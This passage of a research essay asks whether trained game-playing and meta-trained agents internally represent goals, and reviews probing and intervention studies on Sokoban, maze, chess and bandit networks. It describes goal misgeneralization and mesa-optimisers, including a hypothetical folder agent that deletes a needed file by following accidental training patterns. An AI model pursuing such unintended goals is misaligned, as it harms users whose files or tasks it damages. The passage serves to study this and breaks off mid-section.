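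A stricter standard requires the network to use the information, and patching and ablation can test whether it does. This standard fits the question of what produces an agent's behaviour much better. It still doesn't separate the goal view from the skill view, because Pengi certainly uses its representation of the bee chasing the penguin. Use also doesn't determine what a state stands for, as the example of the file with a second copy on a disk in a drawer showed.

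Many philosophers therefore add that a representation must be able to be wrong. When the folder agent leaves that file alone, it is mistaken if the state behind this behavior stands for "nobody can recover this file", but right if the state stands for "this file appears only once". To call it a mistake, researchers need an independent reason to prefer the first description. A common proposal is that a state stands for whatever it was useful for detecting during training, but the CoinRun levels show that training can fail to settle this. The agent that ran past the coin may have been wrong about where the coin was or right about where the level ended.

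Goals need a different version of this standard, because a goal can be unfulfilled but not true or false. A thermostat set to 20 degrees isn't mistaken when the room is at 15. An agent with an unfulfilled goal should act to fulfill it. To support the goal view, researchers need to find a state and show three things about it, none of which a probe can establish on its own: the agent uses it, it specifies a condition the world may fail to meet, and it still guides the agent when the route to that condition changes.

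### Three networks that behave alike

A toy example shows how the tests work together. A robot moves on a grid of three rows and four columns, with walls around the outside and a charger in the top right corner. It can stand on any of the 12 squares, so there are 12 situations. Three networks can control it.

- The goal network stores the charger's position as a separate value. It finds the shortest route there from the robot's square, and moves sideways first when routes are equally short.
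- The shared-mechanism network applies one procedure everywhere. It moves right if the square to the right is free, otherwise up if the square above is free, and otherwise it stops.
- The list network stores 12 separate responses, one for each square, and takes no notice of anything except which square the robot is on.

All three move right from the nine squares in the first three columns, move up from the lower two squares in the last column, and stop at the charger, so they get the same score on any measure of behaviour in these situations. A probe cannot find the goal either, because it needs examples with different answers and the charger never moves.

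Suppose a researcher now makes one change inside each network. She replaces the goal network's stored position with the top left-hand corner, changes "right" to "left" in the shared-mechanism network, and changes one response from "right" to "left" in the list network. The first two networks again behave identically, moving left and then up from every square until they reach the top left-hand corner. The list network behaves differently on only one square. So a change that sends an agent to a new destination from every square is not enough to show that the agent represents its destination.

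A destination in the middle of the grid does distinguish the first two networks. The goal network can have any square as its goal and approach it from any side. To reach the middle, the shared-mechanism network would have to move right from some squares and left from others, and changing its preferred directions can't make it do that.

New obstacles reveal differences between the networks without any change to their internals. If a crate is on the third square of the bottom row and the robot starts at the bottom left, the goal network and the shared-mechanism network both go around the crate, while the list network keeps pushing against it. If the crate is on the third square of the top row and the robot starts at the top left, the shared-mechanism network gets stuck because it can move neither right nor up. The goal network moves down a row, passes the crate and goes back up to the charger.

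| Test | Goal network | Shared-mechanism network | List network | Same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 original situations | Reaches the charger | Reaches the charger | Reaches the charger | All three |
| Remove the goal, the mechanism or one response | Fails on every square | Fails on every square | Fails on one square | Goal and shared mechanism |
| One change that points to the top left | Goes there from every square | Goes there from every square | Changes on one square | Goal and shared mechanism |
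| One change that points to a middle square | Goes there from every square | Cannot do it | Cannot do it | Shared mechanism and list |
| Crate in the bottom row | Goes round it | Goes round it | Pushes against it | Goal and shared mechanism |
| Crate in the top row | Goes round it | Stops | Pushes against it | None |

Some of the networks fit more than one view. The skill view allows both the shared-mechanism network and the list network, since neither represents the charger as an outcome. The tacit knowledge view rules out the list network but allows the other two, because both process all 12 situations through a common factor. Removing a part therefore tests for tacit knowledge but can't distinguish a goal from a skill.

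Passing the test in the last row of the table doesn't show that a network represents a goal, because a slightly better mechanism without one would pass too. Suppose the second network also stopped whenever it reached the charger and moved down when it could move neither right nor up. It would behave as before in the 12 original situations and get round the crate in the top row. For any particular obstacle, someone can design a mechanism without a goal that gets round it. Failing the test doesn't show that a network lacks a goal either. The goal network gets round the crate only because it also encodes how the squares connect, including what happens when it moves down, which none of the 12 situations required. Without that information, it might get stuck even though it represented the charger correctly.

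Setting a new destination is harder to imitate, provided that researchers try many destinations and start the robot from squares they didn't use when they looked for the goal. The test is most informative for agents trained with several goals, because researchers can copy a goal from one run into another instead of inventing one. If the charger was always in the same corner during training, the network has only ever held one goal, and any other value is outside its normal range.

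Real networks may also give intermediate results. If one change redirected the robot on the nine squares where it used to move right but had no effect on the other three, the network would have a mechanism for moving right but no single mechanism for reaching the charger.

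## What has been found inside game-playing agents

Researchers have run several of these tests on networks that learned to play games. The best understood of these networks plays Sokoban, a puzzle game. In the version most studies use, the player moves around an eight-by-eight grid with walls and has to push four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. One careless push can therefore make a level impossible to finish, and avoiding such mistakes usually requires considering more than the nearby squares.

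### A network without a planner

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learns by reinforcement learning alone and is not given a model of the game. It also has no built-in planner, the code that many strong game programs use to try out moves in a model of the game and compare the results.

The network's memory has three layers with 32 channels each, and each channel is a grid laid out like the board, with one number for every square. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and researchers call each pass a tick. The memory carries over between moves, so the network can keep working on a level while it plays.

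DRC agents behave like planners. They do very well at Sokoban, and they solve more levels if they get extra computation steps before their first move. A large collection of learned habits might produce the same behaviour, so researchers had to examine the agents' internal computations to determine whether they plan.

### Reading the plan and rewriting it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts because of them. They guessed that a Sokoban agent would plan by tracking, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Neither is visible on the board, and Bush and colleagues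 could label them only by looking back at what the agent did in the rest of the level.

The researchers trained linear probes on recordings of 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The smallest probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for a single square, and it had 160 adjustable parameters, too few to compute much by itself. It predicted both directions far better than a probe that received the raw board. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the input improved the raw-board probe a lot and the network's probe hardly at all. The network therefore seems to store its prediction for each square at the matching place in its memory. The comparison favors the network's probe, because the raw-board probe received only the squares it was given, whereas the network's memory can draw on the whole level. The result means that the network has computed something about its own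 future, but it could have done so without planning.

Better evidence of planning came from giving the network more time before it acted. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the directions that the probes decoded from its memory matched its later behaviour increasingly well. In individual levels, the probes showed the network planning a shorter route, dropping it because it was blocked, and settling on a longer one. They also tested copies of the network saved during training. The more accurately the probes decoded the two directions in a copy, the more additional levels that copy solved when given extra ticks before moving.

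They then tried to change the agent's plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels the agent had to walk the route, and in others it had to push a box along it. To steer the agent onto the long route, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the network's memory along the short route, and the direction for the long route's first move at the start of that route. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with directions from random probes.

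| Layer edited | Walking route, trained probe | Walking route, random probe | Box route, trained probe | Box route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes give reason for some caution. On the walking routes, their success rates had a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points at the third layer, so some arbitrary directions must have diverted the agent quite often. The evidence is clearest for the box routes at the third layer, because the random probes almost always failed there. The 200 levels of each type also come from only 25 designs, which Bush and colleagues rotated and reflected.

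The agent's behavior after an edit is more informative than the percentages. The edits ruled out the short route and supplied one direction of the long one. The network filled in the rest and still got the box to its target, which an edit that only forced the next move would not achieve.

Du and Chung (2026) partially checked the earlier paper's findings in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They gave teams of AI research agents, which had no web access, a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans. Du and Chung had divided the earlier paper into 11 findings, and the teams recovered 8.33 of them on average. The teams did best on findings about what probes could read from the network and worse on findings from interventions. This isn't an independent replication, because Chung worked on both papers, and the original paper may have been in the language models'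 training data. But simpler research systems built on the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings, which suggests that memory alone wasn't enough.

The teams missed the most specific finding, that the network searches forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Bush and colleagues had concluded this from pictures of the developing plans.

### How the network builds a route

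Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the mechanism behind this search in another DRC network. They inspected all 96 channels and could read the network's plan without probes from 59 "path channels", most of which stand for movement in one direction. A high value at a square in a "box down" channel means that the agent will push a box down when it is on that square. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later moves, so the network can plan to push one box down from a square now and another box right from the same square later. Of the other 37 channels, eight mainly mark the targets, eight pass on the next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

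To check whether the plan is in the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps but let those channels respond to the latest observation. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the first group is larger, they also did this to 37 path channels chosen at random, and the drop was still 41.3%.

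The network extends its routes through kernels, small grids of weights that make the number at each square depend on the numbers around it. In a simplified version for one row of squares, let $r(x)$ be the activation of the "box right" channel at the $x$-th square from the left. Each update then works roughly like this:

$$r'(x) = r(x) + a\,r(x-1) + b\,r(x+1)$$

When $a$ and $b$ are positive, the term with $a$ extends a route forwards from a box, and the term with $b$ extends it backwards from a target. The same formula also removes dead ends. A wall makes the activation at its square negative, the term with $b$ lowers the activation on the square before it, and after a few updates the activations along the whole dead end fade. The real network has further kernels that let a route turn a corner, but these are weaker, so the route continues straight where it can. Where two routes compete for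 the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other until one route is left.

To test the pruning directly, Taufeeque and colleagues found moments when part of a route had faded next to a square with a negative activation, and made that activation positive. This preserved the route in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels, but only 48.9% in the short-term channels, where negative activations also have other uses.

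Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most had the same pattern of suppression between directions, so the first network was probably not a fluke. But all five have the same design and play the same game, and that design suits a method that spreads from square to square. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but in less detail. Taufeeque and colleagues also can't explain how the Sokoban network decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes which route it chooses.

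### One board, square by square

This invented example uses a board with one box, small enough to follow completely. Columns run from A to D and rows from 1 to 4, with walls around the outside. The agent starts on A1, the box is on B2 and the target is on D4. The arrows show the plan the network should settle on.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent | | | |
| 2 | | box ↓ | | |
| 3 | | ↓ | wall | wall |
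| 4 | | → | → | target |

At first the network has only the beginnings of routes. The box on B2 produces weak activations for pushing it in several directions, including down and right. The target on D4 produces an activation for "right" on C4, because a box that moves right from C4 lands on the target. No route into D4 starts from above, because D3 is a wall.

Over the next few ticks, "down" spreads from B2 to B3, and "right" spreads from B2 through C2 to D2, where it meets the outer wall. The "right" route can't turn downward there because of the wall on D3, so a negative activation travels back through C2 to B2. Meanwhile, the target's route grows backwards from C4 to B4. A box that moves down from B3 arrives on B4, so the "down" route and the target's route join, and each strengthens the other through the kernels for corners.

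"Down" and "right" now compete on B2, and "down" wins because it is part of a complete route, while "right" leads nowhere. D4 gets no arrow because the channels that mark targets stop the route there.

To push the box down from B2, the agent must first get behind it, on B1. The channels for the agent's movement therefore copy the box's "down" arrows one square higher, onto B1 and B2. A short route then connects A1 to B1, and its first step, "right", is the only part of the plan that the network outputs. After two pushes, the box is on B4 and the agent is on B3. The agent then walks through A3 to A4 and pushes the box right twice.

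### Does this network represent a goal?

The plan on this board has most of what the goal view requires. It ends with the box on D4, where the box isn't yet, and the ablations show that the network uses the plan. The end state also stays the same when the route changes, since the agents that Bush and colleagues diverted still delivered their boxes. If the level's designer moved the target from D4 to D2, the same weights would put "right" on B2 and C2 instead.

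On a more sceptical reading, the network represents where things are and where they are going to go, but carries out its purpose without representing it, much as Cummins's rubber band carries out the rule that it stretches. The target channels encode where the marked squares are, which is a fact about the board, like the position of a wall. None of the channels found so far represents the rule that boxes belong on targets. That rule seems to exist only in the weights, which start a route at every target. Changing a target's position in the network's memory could not make it keep boxes off the targets or line them up along a wall.

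As an objection to the goal view, this sets too high a standard for having a goal. A thermostat's dial represents 20 degrees, but the rule that the room should match the dial is built into the wiring. If an agent had to represent such a rule before it could have a goal, it would presumably also need a rule for acting on that rule, and Ryle's regress would start again. Any system that acts on a represented goal must ultimately do so because it is built that way. It is fair to conclude that the Sokoban network represents particular outcomes, such as a box on D4, and that its general purpose is at most tacit.

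Unlike a thermostat, whose dial is separate from its thermometer, a target channel seems to both set the goal and register what is on the board. If a researcher switched on the target channels at an empty square and the agent pushed a box there, she might have given it either a new goal or a false belief that the square was marked. In Sokoban, every marked square is a place where a box belongs, so training did not favor representing the goal separately from the belief. It would have if some levels had included a signal that boxes should stay off the marked squares.

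The rule about boxes and targets may be tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, because it appears to have a causal common factor. The same kernels build routes everywhere on the board, and changing them changes route-building everywhere. When Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened these and related weights by 20 to 40%, the network could hold longer routes together and solved a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, counting the outer walls. But part of this common factor comes from the network's design, since a convolutional network applies the same weights at every square regardless of training. In the part the design left to training, the network developed separate kernels for up, down, left and right, so it has at least four common factors rather than one.

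Speed is the clearest case of a purpose that the network does not represent. The network loses 0.1 of reward for each step and normally takes the shortest route. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two half-built routes into its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the long route was three squares short and the short route two, it chose the short one. It therefore prefers short routes because they usually connect first, and nothing in the path channels measures length. Saving steps, which an observer would take to be the agent's goal, is a side effect of how quickly routes grow.

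Taufeeque and colleagues draw the bolder conclusion that "mesa-optimisers" exist, meaning trained systems that pursue goals of their own through internal reasoning, and claim their network as proof. They treat the strengths of the path channels as a learned measure of value, which differs from the reward because it ignores route length. The internal search is well established. Whether it has a goal of its own depends on how much of the purpose must be in the activations rather than the weights, and here their evidence supports the modest version of the claim. That evidence is still awkward for the skill view, because a route, once formed, specifies pushes that are dozens of moves away and determines what the agent does now. This holds even if, as a defender could argue, the routes grow like Dreyfus's soap film, with each square responding only to its neighbours.

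These results suggest the hypothesis that trained networks represent what varies between tasks in their activations and store what stays constant in their weights. This network's activations represent the positions of boxes, walls and targets, which changed from level to level, while the purpose, which was always the same, ended up in the weights. If the hypothesis holds generally, a requirement that applied in every training task may be hard to find or adjust in an agent's activations, however reliably the agent follows it.

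### The maze and the corner

An older experiment shows what can happen when a feature of the task stays constant in training by accident. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the CoinRun result, also trained networks to steer a mouse through mazes to cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which rebuilds the task, traces the idea to Evan Hubinger, who in 2019 suggested a navigation task in which the goal's location could stand in for the goal itself. In the best-known version, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. The network was rewarded only for reaching the cheese and was never told that the corner mattered.

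Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined this network after training, with the cheese in other places. In some mazes the mouse went to the cheese, and in others it ignored the cheese and headed for the top right. To find out why, they collected about 5,000 mazes containing a square where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner divide. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time from the distance between the cheese and the corner, and the distance from the dividing square to the cheese, measured both in a straight line and along the path. The straight-line distance mattered even after they allowed for the length of the path, although the mouse has to follow the path. Being close to the cheese on the screen seems to draw the mouse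 towards it.

They then looked at 128 channels about halfway through the network and found 11 that activate where the cheese is. To test these channels, they copied the activations from one maze into another. The mouse's most likely move at the dividing square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, though not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

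Mini and colleagues found that changing just one of 32,768 activations in a trained policy network was often enough to send the mouse to a place they chose. At the time, they believed they were the first to locate goal representations inside such a network. Their control was only partial, though, and weakened the further the chosen place was from the path to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels helped only slightly. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

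This result is intermediate by the tests in the previous section. A network with a single, separable goal should have sent the mouse wherever the edit pointed, but this one still drew it partly towards the corner whatever the cheese channels contained. This fits the hypothesis about constants and variables quite well. The cheese moved around within the block, so the network had to track it over the last few squares, while the block never moved. But the corner isn't encoded only in the weights. Mini and colleagues compared the network's activations in a maze with those in a version where the reachable top-right point was higher up. Adding the difference to the activations drew the mouse more strongly towards the corner, so the activations must carry some information about where the corner is. Oddly, subtracting the same difference did not push the mouse away.

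As with the target channels, it is unclear whether editing an activation that represents cheese at a location changes the mouse's goal or only its perception of what is there. Mini and colleagues found support for the second interpretation. Subtracting the activations that the cheese had added often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. "Retargeting" may therefore be too strong a word for an intervention that has an effect similar to showing the network cheese.

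The maze network does show how an unstated regularity in training can become part of what an agent pursues. As in CoinRun, heading for the usual place led to reward throughout training. The process that lets an agent learn sensible unstated requirements will also lead it to learn accidental patterns its trainers haven't noticed, and nothing in the training data distinguishes the two. Suppose the folder agent had practised only on folders where the large files were the ones worth keeping. It might learn to protect large files, and its trainers might not discover this until it deleted a small file that mattered, such as a contract.

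Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same effect on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, for example a red cross. Most of the agents then went through a second stage of training with a different object. Afterwards Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects, many of which it had never had a reason to choose between, and recorded which it reached first. They checked whether the choices of each agent fitted a single score $s$ for every object, with

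$$P(A \text{ before } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If one object scores 2 and another scores 1, for instance, the agent should pick the first about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences in situations their training had left open.

Those preferences depended on the agents' training history. They generally depended more on shape than colour, which agrees with earlier findings about networks of this type. Features that an agent learned to seek in the first stage still attracted it after the second, even if the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second object's new features. An agent's current task can therefore be a poor predictor of what it will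 pursue elsewhere.

However, consistent preferences are fully compatible with the skill view, so they are not evidence of represented goals. A network that tended to move toward crosses and, more weakly, toward anything red would also fit the formula, with each object's score being the sum of the two tendencies.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a harder test than the small worlds of Sokoban and the mazes. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally searches through possible continuations, guided by a neural network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies that network without the search. The network alone picks a move after a single pass through its 15 layers, yet it reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. An important difference from the DRC is that this network learned to imitate the results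 of the search, so its training examples came from explicit planning.

The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could look for signs of future moves at the squares where those moves would end. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not. In each puzzle, the player makes a first move, the opponent replies, and the player makes a second move that completes the plan. One square at a time, they replaced the network's activations with those from a slightly altered position that had a different best move. In the tenth layer, doing this on the square where the player's second move would end lowered the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13% on average. Measured in log odds, the most important of the unrelated squares had less than a third of that effect. They also found a component that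 passes information from the square of the later move back to the square of the earlier one. A probe identified the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

They claim only that the network looks ahead in some positions, and their results justify this caution. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square where the player has just moved, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted puzzles by such patterns and found that different components matter for different types of position, and that for some types no single component stands out. He also found traces of moves further ahead, up to the seventh counting both players' moves, although by then the probes were not much better than chance. In positions with two good continuations,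 disturbing the squares for one often made the network switch to the other, as expected if it looks ahead along several lines. But the differences between types of position suggest that the network relies more on a set of specialised look-ahead methods than on a single general procedure like the Sokoban network's.

Even a working look-ahead mechanism doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's final output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", an intermediate layer gave the right move and the final layer did not. They repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 of these puzzles and found that look-ahead worked much as before. The player's later move could still be read from the network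 and still affected the output. In 87.3% of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network mostly played a quiet move instead.

The researchers suspected that the late layers contain a learned preference for safe play. To test this, they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Steering in random directions had much less effect. However, the steering did more than recover solutions that the network had already found. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network also solved about a third of those for which no layer had found the answer. It gained 519 puzzles in total but failed 129 that it had solved before, possibly because caution is often right in chess.

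The training objective doesn't explain the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these positions, it put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the network would have learned to play the sacrifice if such positions had come up in training, but they probably never did. The quiet move is usually better in ordinary games, and the network seems to have applied that pattern to positions where it doesn't hold, as the mouse did with the corner.

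Unlike the mouse, the chess network contained the better answer. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the part of the network that predicts the game's result rated the player's chances higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. So an agent can have both a habit and a plan, and finding the plan doesn't establish that the agent will follow it. A folder agent could work out that a file has no backup, represent what deleting it would do, and delete it anyway because old files had nearly always been safe to remove in training.

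## How agents infer a task that nobody names

The Sokoban network had the same purpose in every level, so its weights could encode that purpose. If an agent's task changes from one episode to the next and nobody tells it which task it has, it must hold what it learns about the current task in its activations. Researchers can therefore look for a representation of the task in those activations and try to replace it with a representation of another task.

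### Adding up evidence about the task

Suppose the folder agent works for many teams. Half of them use their shared folder as scratch space and store finished work elsewhere, while the other half use it as their only archive. Nobody tells the agent which kind of folder it is in, but 80% of the files in a scratch folder have "draft" in their names, compared with 20% in an archive.

An ideal reasoner would keep track of the posterior, which is the probability of each task given everything it has seen. Let the history $h$ consist of the file names $o_1, \dots, o_n$, and suppose that these depend on the kind of folder but not on each other. For each task $\tau$, Bayes' rule then gives

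$$P(\tau \mid h) \;\propto\; P(\tau)\prod_i P(o_i \mid \tau)$$

where $P(\tau)$ is the prior, the probability of the task before any evidence. With only two tasks, scratch ($S$) and archive ($A$), it is easier to work with the log-odds:

$$L = \ln\frac{P(S \mid h)}{P(A \mid h)} = \ln\frac{P(S)}{P(A)} + \sum_i \ln\frac{P(o_i \mid S)}{P(o_i \mid A)}$$

The priors are equal here, so the first term is zero. Each draft adds $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, about 1.39, and each file that isn't a draft subtracts the same amount. After two drafts, $L = 2\ln 4 \approx 2.77$, so the odds of a scratch folder are 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94.

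The agent can calculate this without remembering the names. Five drafts and three other files, in any order, also give $2\ln 4$. The sum is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it leads to the same posterior as the whole history would. After ten files there are 1,024 possible sequences of drafts and other files but only 11 possible sums. The agent could therefore store everything it has learned about the kind of folder it is in as a single number.

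Training over many tasks rewards an agent for tracking this number, even if no reward ever mentions kinds of folder. Suppose that deleting an old file earns 1 in a scratch folder and costs 9 in an archive, while leaving it alone earns nothing. Over all the training episodes in which the agent has seen the same history, deleting a file earns on average

$$P(S \mid h) - 9\,P(A \mid h)$$

The expected reward for deleting old files is $0.8 - 1.8 = -1$ after one draft and $7/17$, or about 0.41, after two. The best policy leaves the files alone after one draft and deletes them after two, so the agent gets more reward if its memory distinguishes a probability of 0.8 from one of 0.94. But the reward depends only on what the agent does, so a network could get the same reward by computing the sum or by learning a separate response to each history.

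Reversing the sign of $L$ would help to distinguish these networks. If an agent has seen two drafts, the reversal lowers its probability of a scratch folder from 0.94 to 0.06, so it should stop deleting old files of every kind. If it then sees another draft, its log-odds should rise only to $-\ln 4$, a probability of 0.2, and it should still not delete them. An intervention that changed only its next action would not affect how it uses later evidence in this way. The reversal should do nothing to an agent that has seen one draft and one other file, because its $L$ is zero.

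A network that behaved like this would have a separable task representation. If one mechanism handled all the histories but researchers couldn't change its estimate of the task without disturbing other processing, the network would have only a shared hidden structure. A network with a separate response to each history would have no sum to reverse. Even a separable $L$ isn't a goal in the internal sense, since it is closer to a belief about the folder. The weights may determine what the agent does in each kind of folder.

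### Meta-trained agents and ideal ones

In meta-training, researchers train an agent with a memory on many tasks so that it learns to adapt to a new one without changing its weights. Pedro Ortega and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds in 2019 that such agents work internally like ideal reasoners. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested this claim experimentally in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). A Bayes-optimal agent starts from the true prior, updates it by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the best expected result.

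The study used 14 tasks simple enough for the researchers to calculate the ideal solution. In ten of them, a recurrent network predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as the tosses of a biased coin. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each training episode lasted 20 steps and had a new coin or new machines. After training, the networks' predictions and winnings were almost indistinguishable from the ideal agent's. In example episodes that ran to step 30, they still did well beyond the training length, which is some evidence that they had not stored a response for every history.

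Mikulik and colleagues then compared the internal states of the meta-trained agent with those of the ideal agent. For a bandit whose machines either pay out or don't, the ideal agent only has to count each machine's successes and failures. They trained one network to translate the meta-trained agent's states into the ideal agent's states, and another to translate in the opposite direction. If the two agents do the same computation, the translated states should match the real ones and lead to the same outputs.

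The meta-trained network's states translated well into the ideal agent's, but the reverse translation was less successful. The network's outputs sometimes changed when they were calculated from a translated ideal state. This reverse test is close to an intervention, since it gives the network a memory containing only the sufficient statistic. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the network stores more than it needs. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, but the network may represent them differently.

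Successful translation into ideal states is weak evidence by itself. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had states that translated well, probably because a large random network gives almost every history a distinct state. A translator powerful enough to do the counting itself can then work out the ideal state from any of those states, which is the problem Hewitt and Liang found with large probes. Judging by the trained networks' outputs, a shared structure probably processes many histories together, but the study doesn't isolate one state that researchers could change to give the agent a different task.

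### Later tests of the claim

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, repeated the translation test on a wider range of tasks. In one, the Tiger task, an agent chooses between two doors. It gains 10 points if it finds the treasure and loses 100 if it finds the tiger. It can give up 1 point to listen for the tiger, but sometimes hears it behind the wrong door. If listening is right 80% of the time, the arithmetic is the same as in the folder example. Opening the door opposite the sound loses 12 points on average after one sound, but gains about 3.5 after two sounds that agree. In a harder version the tiger can move, so the agent also has to give older sounds less weight.

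One study compared conventional meta-trained agents, which learn only from reward, with agents that have a separate module for predicting the next observation and reward. Both kinds came close to the best possible return on most tasks. But the conventional agents' internal states were consistently further from the ideal than the predictive agents' were, so good behaviour didn't require a compact record of the evidence. In the hardest Tiger task, only the predictive agents came close to the best return.

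The conventional agents failed in a more specific way on an 11-armed bandit. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave a very small reward, but its size identified the best arm, so a reward of 0.3 meant arm 3. The agents learned to try the eleventh arm first, but then did not consistently choose the arm it identified.

The predictive agents provide better evidence of a separable representation, partly because of their design. Kuo and colleagues trained the prediction module without using the reward for the agent's choices, and the part that chose actions received only that module's small summary of the past. The design therefore separated estimating the situation from using that estimate. It also helped when the task changed. The researchers trained agents on the version with the moving tiger, using sounds that were 70% reliable, and then tested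 them with sounds that were 80% reliable. The predictive agents scored -15.9 on average, close to the best possible return, while the conventional ones scored -25.6.

Recurrent networks have to compress the past into a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier step. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes a common account of how transformers adapt after supervised training on many tasks. In this account, the network implicitly forms a posterior over tasks, samples one task from it, and acts optimally for that task. This method is called Thompson sampling in bandit problems.

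In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this account on three kinds of transformer trained on bandits, using two conditions that any posterior sampler must meet. The first is that the agent's choices depend on the history only through the sufficient statistic. They sorted past results from lowest to highest reward, or changed individual rewards without changing each arm's average. Neither change should have affected the probability of choosing an arm, but both did, for all three kinds of transformer and at every history length tested.

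The second condition is that an agent can't expect its own opinion to shift in a particular direction. In the folder example, an agent that has seen two drafts should expect the next file to be a draft with probability 13/17. A draft would raise its probability of a scratch folder to 64/65, and any other file would lower it to 4/5. The average of the two is

$$\tfrac{13}{17}\cdot\tfrac{64}{65} + \tfrac{4}{17}\cdot\tfrac{4}{5} = \tfrac{16}{17}$$

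which is the probability it started with. Chen and colleagues let two of the transformers continue an episode using their own predictions of actions and rewards, and checked whether their choice probabilities stayed the same on average. One transformer failed every test and the other failed all but two, even though its winnings in one type of bandit closely followed those of Thompson sampling. Sensitivity to order wasn't the main cause, because versions designed to ignore order still failed the remaining tests.

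These results rule out an exact running sum in the networks tested, but not an approximate one. Each statistical test compared 5,000 cases, enough to detect very small deviations, and a low p-value doesn't measure a deviation's size. The tests also use only the networks' outputs, so they can't distinguish a shared but imperfect mechanism from a set of responses. Experiments by Reuter and colleagues, summarised in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), provide positive evidence, because suitably trained transformers often matched or approached established methods for calculating posteriors. Reuter and colleagues trained their networks to infer hidden variables directly, whereas Chen and colleagues trained theirs to choose or predict actions.

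A transformer may also organise the evidence quite differently from a running sum. *From Memories to Maps* (Fang, 2025) examined one that had learned to adapt to planning tasks modelled on rodent experiments. It stored intermediate results alongside its memories of earlier steps and retrieved them when it had to decide. This strategy differs from both standard descriptions, learning the value of actions directly and planning with a model. It relies on a shared structure spread over many memories, so swapping the task might require changing several of them at once.

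### Memory and planning in ForageWorld

The bandit and door tasks are small enough that an ideal solution can be calculated. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies agents in ForageWorld, a simulated environment for which nobody has calculated one. The arena is 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees only a 9 by 11 window of it. The agent has to find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when it is tired and avoid predators. Cows become scarce where it has eaten them, so it has to leave a feeding place and return later. When it dies, it starts again in a new arena. It gets no reward for exploring or remembering. At each step it earns 0.5 if its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one that is below.

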